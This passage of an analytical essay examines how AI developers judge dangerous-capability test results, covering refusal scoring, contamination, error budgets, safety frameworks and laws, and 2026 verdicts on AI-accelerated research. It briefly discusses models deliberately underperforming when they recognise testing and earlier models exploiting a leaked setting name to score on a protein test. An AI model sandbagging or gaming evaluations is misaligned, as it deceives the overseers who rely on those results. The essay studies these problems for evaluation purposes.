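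If OpenAI ran the test once, those scores mean that Astra got 38 questions right, refused 16 and got 6 wrong. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the raw score is about 73%, so a developer using that score could comfortably rule out that Astra had reached the cutoff. The lower bound on the adjusted score is about 82%, so a developer using that score could conclude just as confidently that Astra was above the cutoff. Both calculations are correct, and the verdict depends on how the developer scores the 16 refusals.

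Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right to reach 80%. If it had guessed among the four options, it would have got about 4 right and scored 70%. If it had done as well on the refused questions as on the 44 it answered, it would have scored 86%. SecureBio makes this last assumption when it leaves refused questions out of its scores. The assumption is reasonable if a model refuses more or less at random, but a model trained for safety mostly refuses the dangerous questions, which may be harder or easier than the rest.

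OpenAI's adjustment is the safest of these choices for ruling out a capability, but it becomes less informative as refusals increase, and a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the High-level tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of its scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

Developers can avoid most of this by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse, as OpenAI did for the Critical-level tests. However, the two versions differ in more than their refusals. The helpful-only version of Astra scored lower than the ordinary version at predicting how mutations affect a human protein (0.35 against 0.40) and slightly higher at predicting which coronaviruses enter which cells (0.45 against 0.42). Taking the higher score each time, as OpenAI did for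 the protein test, is a sensible precaution.

### Leaks, memory and faulty grading

A confidence interval does not show whether a leak gave a model points for something other than the skill under test. In the protein-binding test that OpenAI retired, some earlier versions of the model learned from a leaked setting name that only one of the five designs worked. If a model had to name exactly the right set of designs, a random guess among the 31 possible sets would succeed about 3% of the time. Using the leak to guess a single design would raise that to 20%, against a cutoff of 30%, without any knowledge of proteins.

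A similar problem is contamination, where a model has seen the test material, or something close to it, during training. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's 100% score on ExploitBench among its achievements, even though OpenAI warned in the system card that exposure to old software flaws might have inflated it.

To check, OpenAI built a second version using only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, says the model scored 39.0% on this version. Contamination probably doesn't account for the whole 61-point gap. The original test gives partial credit and combines the best progress from five attempts, whereas OpenAI describes the newer results by how often the model gained full control. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit.

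The contamination did not undermine OpenAI's verdict that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, because the case is strong even without the ExploitBench score. During the newer test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before, so it can't have remembered them. It also solved 99.2% of the challenges in a test built from privately written programs, with four attempts at each, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

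Faulty tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws, could not identify the causes of the flaws accurately enough, which limited how high models could score. OpenAI added an AI agent to check the causes. It also dropped a test of AI research skills after finding that some problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. If a fifth of a test's problems are impossible, a model that can solve 60% of the others will score 48%, which would appear to be safely below a cutoff of 55%.

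Tests that avoid contamination reduce a systematic error, but they often have fewer questions, which increases random error. Turner describes Bio-Probe, an exploratory test that OpenAI introduced in the GPT-6.2 card. It asks models to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, and it uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the answers. But if OpenAI marked each prediction as right or wrong, a score near 50% would have a 95% interval of about 20 points either way.

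### Ability that the tests miss

OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different tools might draw out more ability. Some results in the Astra card suggest how much this can matter. In long simulated cyberattacks run by the security company Irregular, Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average but solved nine of the ten challenges at least once. The second figure matters more to an attacker who can keep trying. Astra's first working browser attack took 29 hours, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

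The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating tests with varied prompts and comparing the results of different methods. It also recommends checking that a low score doesn't come from a model deliberately underperforming, which it might do if it recognises that it is being tested. Developers can partly measure how far their tests understate a model's abilities by retesting the model months later with the best methods then available and recording how much its score rises.

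### From the test to the laboratory

Even if a developer measured a model's score perfectly, it would still have to decide what the score means for someone trying to build a weapon. Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight AI developers in 2025 and concluded that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is very hard to interpret. They considered SecureBio's virology test more informative than most because it targets practical laboratory knowledge. They were less impressed by ProtocolQA because its errors are artificial and an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

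Ho and Berg also pointed out that written tests barely cover manual skill or access to a laboratory. They did not find strong evidence that the models of the time could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic had been largely right to take precautions with Claude Opus 4, because the existing tests could not rule out the danger.

The best evidence on this gap comes from an experiment in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, all participants worked alone on five tasks that represent parts of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose models that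 did well on biology tests, including ProtocolQA and the virology test, and used them without the usual safety filters.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Yet OpenAI's o3, one of the available models, had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). METR is an AI testing organisation, and its researcher Luca Righetti helped run the trial.

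The AI models were some help. Participants with access to them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without access. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

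Tests on a computer suggest a much larger improvement. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a science background answered written questions, and 47 with science and programming experience worked on longer computer tasks. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. That ratio isn't directly comparable with 1.42, since the studies used different people and tasks. Still, a developer that expected the same fourfold improvement in a laboratory would probably have been far too alarmed.

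The laboratory trial is also a proxy, and could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified, which removed obstacles a real attacker would face, but a determined attacker might spend much longer than eight weeks. Two in five of the participants who had AI never uploaded a picture. Better training might have helped them get more from the models, although heavier users did no better at growing cells. The models are well over a year old, so the result can't show what a novice could do with Astra.

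Experts were poor at predicting the outcome. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The respondents forecast a completion rate on the core tasks of 12% without AI and 27% with it, overestimating both the novices and the models. Developers rely on similar expert opinion when they choose a proxy or set a cutoff.

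### Why statistics still matter

Sampling error still matters. The laboratory trial was much closer to the real task than any question set, but it had far more sampling error. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI use causing either a large harm or a large benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Even with a one-sided test, they would have needed roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

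The combined estimate gave an 85.5% chance that AI helps novices, although a reader who ignored the statistics might take the trial as proof that it doesn't. Developers can usually afford fewer people or tasks when a test is more realistic, so the verdict depends more on chance.

Developers also need statistics to measure many systematic errors. A developer measuring how much improved prompts raise a score has to compare two scores, each with its own random error. The same is true when comparing scores on old and new questions, or scores from an AI grader and a human grader.

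### An illustrative error budget

Laboratories correct for the systematic errors they can measure and allow for uncertainty in the correction. A developer can do something similar by estimating how much each error might have lowered a model's score and adding those amounts to the score. It should declare the model below the cutoff only if the adjusted score is still below it.

The numbers in this example are invented. A model scores 44% on 400 questions, and the cutoff is 60%. It refused 4% of the questions, and the developer counts those refusals as correct. Sampling error adds 4.1 points for a one-sided 95% bound. The developer adds another 6 points for weak elicitation, because that was the largest gain it found when it retested several older models with improved methods.

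| Percentage points, except the first row | Starting case | Shorter test | More refusals | Weaker elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 400 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Raw score | 44.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Refusals | 4.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Sampling | 4.1 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Elicitation | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Highest plausible score | 58.1 | 62.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| Can rule out 60%? | Yes | No | No | No |

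In the starting case, the developer can rule out that the model has reached the cutoff, with 1.9 points to spare. It can no longer do so if the test is a quarter as long, if the model refuses 7% of the questions, or if the allowance for elicitation rises to 9 points. The raw score is the same in all four cases.

The budget also shows when more questions would help. Refusals and elicitation together add 10 points in the starting case, so if the raw score were 50% or higher, adding questions could not rule out 60%. The developer would have to reduce the refusals or improve the elicitation instead. At a raw score of 47%, 400 questions would be too few but about 750 would be enough.

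The result depends on how the developer combines the allowances as well as on their size. Scientists often combine independent errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root, because random errors tend to cancel out. In the starting case, this would reduce the total allowance from 14.1 points to 8.3, and the developer could rule out the cutoff in all four columns. But refusals and weak elicitation both lower the score, so they can't cancel each other and it is safer to add them in full. The developer should also exclude refusals from its estimate of the elicitation gain to avoid counting them twice.

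The same approach leaves almost no margin for gains from better elicitation in Astra's ProtocolQA result. The upper bound was only about 0.7 points below the cutoff, and few developers could honestly promise that better methods would add less than that.

### What has no number yet

The budget covers only the distance between a score and a cutoff, not the possibility that the cutoff is in the wrong place or that the test covers the wrong skill. A developer also can't use older models to estimate how much a newer one deliberately underperforms, because the newer one might be better at it. Leaving these entries blank is better than inventing figures, as long as the developer doesn't treat the blanks as zero.

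More laboratory trials could eventually fill part of the gap. Researchers could measure how much several models help novices, then compare the results with the models' test scores to estimate how well the scores predict real help. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers run before each release. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which METR considers comparable to the cost of a leading biology benchmark. Four new leading models came out during that trial, so developers could not wait for a trial before every release. METR therefore limits the proposal to releases that a developer can reverse or add safeguards to afterwards.

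Researchers don't yet have a comparable result for the higher thresholds. A trial of whether AI helps experts create novel weapons would need teams of scarce specialists, strict oversight and some way to measure success at something nobody has done before. The novice trial is a reason to suspect that written tests exaggerated the danger from beginners in 2025, but it doesn't justify assuming the same about experts, who already have the laboratory skills the beginners lacked and are more likely to notice when a model is wrong.

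## Whether safety frameworks and laws set error tolerances and margins

Developers can commit to an error tolerance before testing a model by writing it into their safety frameworks. Readers could predict the developer's verdict from the test scores if a framework specified five things: a numeric cutoff, a decision rule, an error tolerance, a safety margin and a rule for conflicting evidence. No leading developer's framework specifies all five. The one that came closest dates from 2023, and its developer has since removed most of the numbers.

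### The buffers in Anthropic's first policy

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) was the first policy of its kind from any company, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The policy measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power it would have taken to train a model without any improvement in methods. Anthropic promised to test for the next level of danger each time effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It aimed to design the tests to trigger when a model had one sixth of the effective compute expected to make it dangerous.

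The fourfold testing interval fits within the sixfold safety margin. Suppose a model would first trigger a test at 100 units of effective compute, so the danger begins at 600. Tested at 99 units, the model doesn't trigger it, and the next test comes at 396. The model triggers that test, and Anthropic still has some room to finish its evaluation before the model reaches 600. If Anthropic tested only after every eightfold increase, the model could go from 99 units to 792 between tests and pass the danger point unnoticed.

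For one capability, autonomous replication, the policy set the cutoff at passing half of a set of tasks. Anthropic would give the model tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, with a budget of about $1,000 per attempt. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved. If a model reached a cutoff and the next safeguards weren't ready, training had to pause. Anthropic could conclude that the test had been too cautious, but it then had to write new tests and update the policy, with the board's approval, before training resumed.

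The policy set no error tolerance. Anthropic listed five sample tasks as placeholders. A model that succeeds on exactly 10% of its tries at each task would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing any one of them. If the tasks are independent, it would pass at least three of the five about 77% of the time. In the other 23% of cases, Anthropic would miss a model of the kind it was worried about. With 20 such tasks, the chance of a miss would fall to about 5%. The buffer would not reliably have made up for these misses. If one happened at 396 units, the next compute-based test would come at almost 1,600, and only the three-monthly tests could have caught the model sooner.

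Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. In the changelog of its current policy, it explains that specific methods can go out of date and that evaluation methods are still too crude to determine how large the buffer should be. Under the October 2024 policy, Anthropic asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's results. It also replaced tests specified in advance with an affirmative case that the model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, and allowed six months instead of three of fine-tuning and similar improvements between assessments.

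Anthropic's public log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) records how well the company kept to the old numbers. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. In one domain, Anthropic relied on rough predictions and hadn't explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

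Neither the compute interval nor the buffer appears in the current version, 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months.

The buffer protected less than it appeared to, because Anthropic couldn't tell whether its tests really triggered with a sixfold margin. Removing it probably didn't make the models of 2024 much more dangerous. But Anthropic could report its lapses only because the policy set numerical limits. With a three-month deadline, anyone can see that a test was three days late, but nobody can measure by how much a model misses the standard of "sufficiently far".

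### What the newer frameworks commit to

OpenAI has two relevant documents. The first is its 2025 Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the 2025 version on 1 September. The second is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations. When OpenAI (2026) announced this second document, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

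xAI's framework of August 2025 is the only other one here with a numeric limit. The table gives the wording or provision behind each answer.

| Framework | Numeric cutoff | Decision rule | Error tolerance | Safety margin | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Half of the autonomy tasks, one success in ten tries | Pause training if a test triggers and safeguards aren't ready | None | Factor of six in effective compute | Replace the test and update the policy before resuming |
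| Anthropic, July 2026 | Only in the definition of automated research | None; a "strong argument" for safety | None | None stated | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
| OpenAI Preparedness, 2025 | Only in the definition of self-improvement | None; tests "indicate" a possible crossing | None | "Conservative upper bound" if a model underperforms on purpose | Left to judgement |
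| OpenAI Governance, 2026 | "Pre-determined" scores, not listed | None; scores inform the verdict | None | "Appropriate safety margins", no size | "Holistic judgment" on all the evidence |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | None | Add safeguards if a crossing can't be ruled out | None | Mentioned in a model report, no size | Left to judgement |
| xAI, August 2025 | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Compare the rate with the limit | None | None stated | None stated |

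Anthropic and OpenAI use numbers to define their thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI seemed to have doubled the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. These numbers make the thresholds clearer, but they don't set how sure the company must be that a model has crossed one. If Anthropic estimated that progress was 1.8 times as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 2.3, its policy wouldn't settle whether that counts as below the threshold.

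Of the newer texts, OpenAI's governance framework explains in most detail how test scores lead to a verdict. OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. According to OpenAI, some tests can help rule a threshold out, but passing them doesn't prove the model has reached it. Experts, red-teamers and outside evaluators then check the findings. The final verdict "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and OpenAI doesn't set in advance how much weight the scores carry in that judgment.

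OpenAI's one example of a safety margin is that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. This is a precautionary default for uncertain cases. It doesn't specify how far below the cutoff a score must be for OpenAI to conclude that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, as a margin would. In its framework, OpenAI also calls its cybersecurity tiers "measurable thresholds", but the top tier concerns exploits against "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI doesn't define "many".

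The 2025 framework comes closer to a statistical rule when it covers models that deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI writes that it could either find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or use a conservative upper bound on how well the model would score without underperforming. Such a bound would also work for ordinary sampling error, but OpenAI doesn't apply it there or explain how to calculate it.

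Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its capability thresholds, again without saying how far below. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in early 2025 that define dangerous levels in words. Meta, for example, asked whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and Microsoft sorted risks into levels from low to critical. Amazon's researchers later used numeric criteria in their weapons trial, including a required 10% improvement, which suggests that a company can find numbers practical in a study before it is willing to commit to them in a policy.

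### xAI's limit of one in twenty

xAI's limit on restricted queries looks like the kind of rule that statisticians ask for. But it measures the model's safeguards and not its capability. A model that knew exactly how to make a nerve agent would meet the limit as long as it usually refused to explain. xAI also set a limit for dishonesty, of less than one in two on a test of whether models lie under pressure, and a model could meet that one while lying 49% of the time. A precise number can still be a lenient one.

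The framework doesn't specify how many queries xAI must use, or whether the 5% limit applies to the observed rate or to a confidence bound. If it applies to the observed rate, a model tested on 200 queries could answer up to nine and still pass. A model whose true rate is exactly 5% would then pass 45% of the time, and one with a true rate of 6% would pass 23% of the time. If xAI instead required the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound to be below 5%, the model could answer no more than four.

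Adding one sentence to the framework would settle this, but it would also make the rule harder to meet, because a model with a true answer rate of 3% is well within the limit but would answer five or more of the 200 queries most of the time. xAI could fix that with a longer test, which is easy to run when the prompts are ones a model should refuse.

### How outside reviewers scored the frameworks

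*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is a more systematic audit. It scores 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each company and criterion, the reviewers gave a score, the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

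Stelling and colleagues scored AI companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state the greatest risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, but found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. They argue that a company without a stated tolerance sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders can't tell when it has become more lenient.

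The reviewers also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% in governance but only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas. That area includes tolerances and margins, so companies have much less good practice to copy on tolerances than on governance.

These percentages depend on a demanding benchmark. Most of the reviewers work at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes risk management for AI, and one of them led the proposal from which they took their criteria. They scored whether the text contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it, so a framework with a badly chosen number could outscore one with a sensible description. The study came out before Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026 and OpenAI's governance framework, so the scores don't apply to those texts. The finding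 on tolerances still seems to hold, since neither company has added a tolerance.

In established risk management, an organisation sets criteria for acceptable risk before it begins its analysis, and later compares its findings with them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) finds that emerging practice in frontier AI often doesn't match established risk management standards, most of which were written for narrower systems. The review sorts open problems into those where the science is unsettled, those where AI practice conflicts with established methods, and those where everyone agrees what to do but companies haven't done it.

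Nobody knows how large one of the missing numbers, the margin for weak elicitation, should be. But metrologists and drug regulators worked out long ago how to allow for sampling error in a test of 100 questions, so a developer that leaves this allowance out of its framework has failed to implement a known method.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter comes closer than any other legal text to addressing uncertain verdicts.

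The Code calls for a signatory to decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. Where suitable, the signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. It must apply these criteria with a safety margin for sources of uncertainty such as later improvements in the model, weak elicitation during tests, and safeguards that people get around. A good error budget would cover much the same errors.

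The Code requires an appropriate margin but leaves its size to the company, and it sets no error tolerance. A company may also express its estimates of risk in words. METR (2025) drew mainly on this chapter of the Code for a template that developers can adapt. The template has headings for the acceptance decision and for estimated timelines to higher tiers, but a company could fill in every heading and still not tell a reader which scores would change its verdict. OpenAI's phrase "appropriate safety margins" closely follows the Code's language, and the Commission would have to decide whether repeating the requirement is enough to meet it.

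California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It doesn't set the thresholds or specify how confident a developer must be before declaring a model below one.

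Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might find it harder to rely on that exception if it wrote "below threshold" when its own analysts had concluded only that the evidence was inconclusive.

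New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish a framework covering their thresholds but lets them choose the numbers. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

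If a law punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks but lets them decide how specific those frameworks are, companies have a reason to be vague. If OpenAI promised that the 95% upper bound on each score would be at least three points below the cutoff, a regulator could check the promise with simple arithmetic. Proving that OpenAI had failed to use an "appropriate" margin would be far harder.

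The companies have also separated their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. Anthropic deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI's official framework under California law is its governance framework, not its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, while the governance framework starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion. But the governance framework leaves out the Preparedness Framework's halt to development at the Critical level, and only bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

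### Fields where the tolerance is a number

Aviation regulators attach numbers to words like "improbable". In the United States and Europe, a catastrophic system failure on a large passenger aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret in their guidance as a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. For failures that are hazardous but not catastrophic, the figure is about one in ten million. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses similar benchmarks for reactors, including less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation.

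Engineers calculate whether an aircraft will have a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. They work out how components could fail together, estimate each failure rate from tests and experience, and combine the results. Manufacturers don't demonstrate the rate by flying the aircraft, because it would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure to put the 95% upper bound below it. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But the systems may share a weakness, so regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

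AI developers can't yet do this kind of calculation for a weapons threshold. They have no measurements of how often a lack of advice stops novices from growing a virus, let alone from completing the other steps of an attack. The comparison therefore gives little support for asking developers to promise one in a billion. Nuclear regulators didn't start with such numbers either. The US commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, nearly 30 years after the country's first commercial nuclear power plant began operating.

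Some researchers have nonetheless suggested figures. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively proposes that companies define their levels by yearly risk before safeguards, and that the level-3 threshold be 100 times lower than the level-4 one. If level 4 began at a yearly risk of one in 10,000, level 3 would begin at one in a million.

A risk limit of this sort would also imply an error tolerance for tests. Suppose a company decides that its mistaken verdicts may add at most a one in 10,000 yearly risk of catastrophe. It thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed the threshold, and a 1% chance per year that a model which has crossed it would cause a catastrophe without the extra safeguards. If the company misses 5% of crossings, the added risk is 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.01, which is exactly one in 10,000. If such a model were ten times as likely to cause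 a catastrophe, the company could miss only 0.5% of crossings. These inputs are guesses, and real ones would be too, but publishing them would let critics argue about the 1% or the 20%, which is more useful than arguing about the word "acceptable".

### Why developers leave the numbers out

Anthropic has given the fullest explanation of why it stopped specifying tests in advance. It wrote that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models. It now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make, but admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. To address this, it would prefer that third parties judge these arguments and that countries harmonise their standards of evidence.

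Competition is another reason. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever its rivals did. The company now says that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI thought that being honest about such constraints was better on balance than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow. But it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

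OpenAI's reasons are more technical. It treats its test results only as a lower bound, and its 2025 framework adds that OpenAI now releases models more often and needs tests that can keep up.

These are good reasons not to write a particular test into a policy. If OpenAI had put the cutoff for its protein-binding test into the Preparedness Framework, it would have had to amend the framework to retire a faulty test. Anthropic's experience with the sixfold buffer is also a reason not to promise a quantity that nobody can measure.

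These are much weaker reasons for leaving out an error tolerance. A commitment to rule out a threshold only if the 95% upper bound is below the cutoff isn't tied to a particular test. It would have applied equally well to the question sets of 2023 and the virus-shell predictions of 2026, and it doesn't require anyone to forecast progress or estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The developer could leave the size of the elicitation margin open and commit only to publishing the figure it used each time.

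Competition isn't much of an obstacle to the calculation such a rule requires, because the calculation costs almost nothing. A developer faces a real expense only if the calculation shows that a test was too small to support the verdict, because it must then run a longer test or apply safeguards that a rival has skipped.

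## Verdicts on AI-accelerated research in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 it was difficult to judge whether a model had crossed Anthropic's threshold for speeding up AI research, because the threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress and the best estimates were very close to that. A verdict ought still to be easier to reach than one on biological weapons, since the threshold is numerical and a developer can look for the effect in its own staff and its own next models. When developers test for weapons capability, they have to infer how a model might help a stranger who has a laboratory.

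Developers track AI's ability to accelerate research because better models could speed up the work that produces still better models. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company describes the most acute danger as progress equivalent to scaling up AI by a factor of 1,000 to 10 billion within a year. Anthropic calls a doubling of the pace of progress a "potential early warning" of this. A company that is late to recognise that a model has crossed the threshold has less time to prepare, though a crossing doesn't mean catastrophe is close.

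### From asking staff to measuring a rate

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic assessed whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. No benchmark measures that directly, but a company can ask its employees about it. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on a survey of how staff used the company's models.

METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and thought it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. For example, if a company asked 20 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher and all 20 said no, up to 14% of its staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence.

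A larger survey would fix that problem, but people would still tend to misjudge their own productivity. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questioned whether Claude Mythos had really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the model that Greenblatt used to connect productivity with progress:

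software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If labour quadruples and computing power stays the same, software improves about 2.1 times as fast, so anyone who believes a fourfold figure should think that a doubling of progress is close. Those who doubt the figure have little reason to rely on such surveys for a verdict. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected a much smaller overall speed-up in 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

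METR also objected in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked a large acceleration before AI fully automates research. The policy that took effect in July covers this case. A model can now cross the threshold either by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or through what the company calls dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the second test as having two parts:

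- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic explained the change in its August report but had already applied both tests in its July system card for Claude Opus 5. It wrote that the model was "not close" to substituting for its researchers and had not crossed the acceleration threshold.

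The replacement test is now much harder to meet than the 2025 one. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, a substantial number of engineers thought that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. Doing so would nearly meet the 2025 wording but fall well short of the current test, which requires replacing the whole research staff.

Anthropic uses CoBench to test whether a model could replace its researchers. The test asks models to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic staff have already solved, leaving out those that Claude Mythos Preview solved reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%. Model 2 fell about 22 points short, which is too much for sampling error to explain unless the test is tiny, so the verdict depended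 on the pace of progress.

### Just under two

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software.

METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

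The public wording places the pace below the threshold of two, while the private wording amounts to "cannot rule out". An estimate of 1.97 supports only the private wording. If the estimate were as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that the true figure was above two would be close to half. Anthropic believed it had probably overestimated, which would lower that chance, but hardly to the 5% that a typical rule-out test allows.

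METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are consistent because Anthropic set the threshold well short of the point of danger. METR's criticism was that Anthropic had understated the acceleration.

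Anthropic kept its verdict in September. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, it found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz notes that the card put the speed-up at a minimum of 1.5 times. The actual speed-up could therefore be below or above twofold.

### METR's estimate

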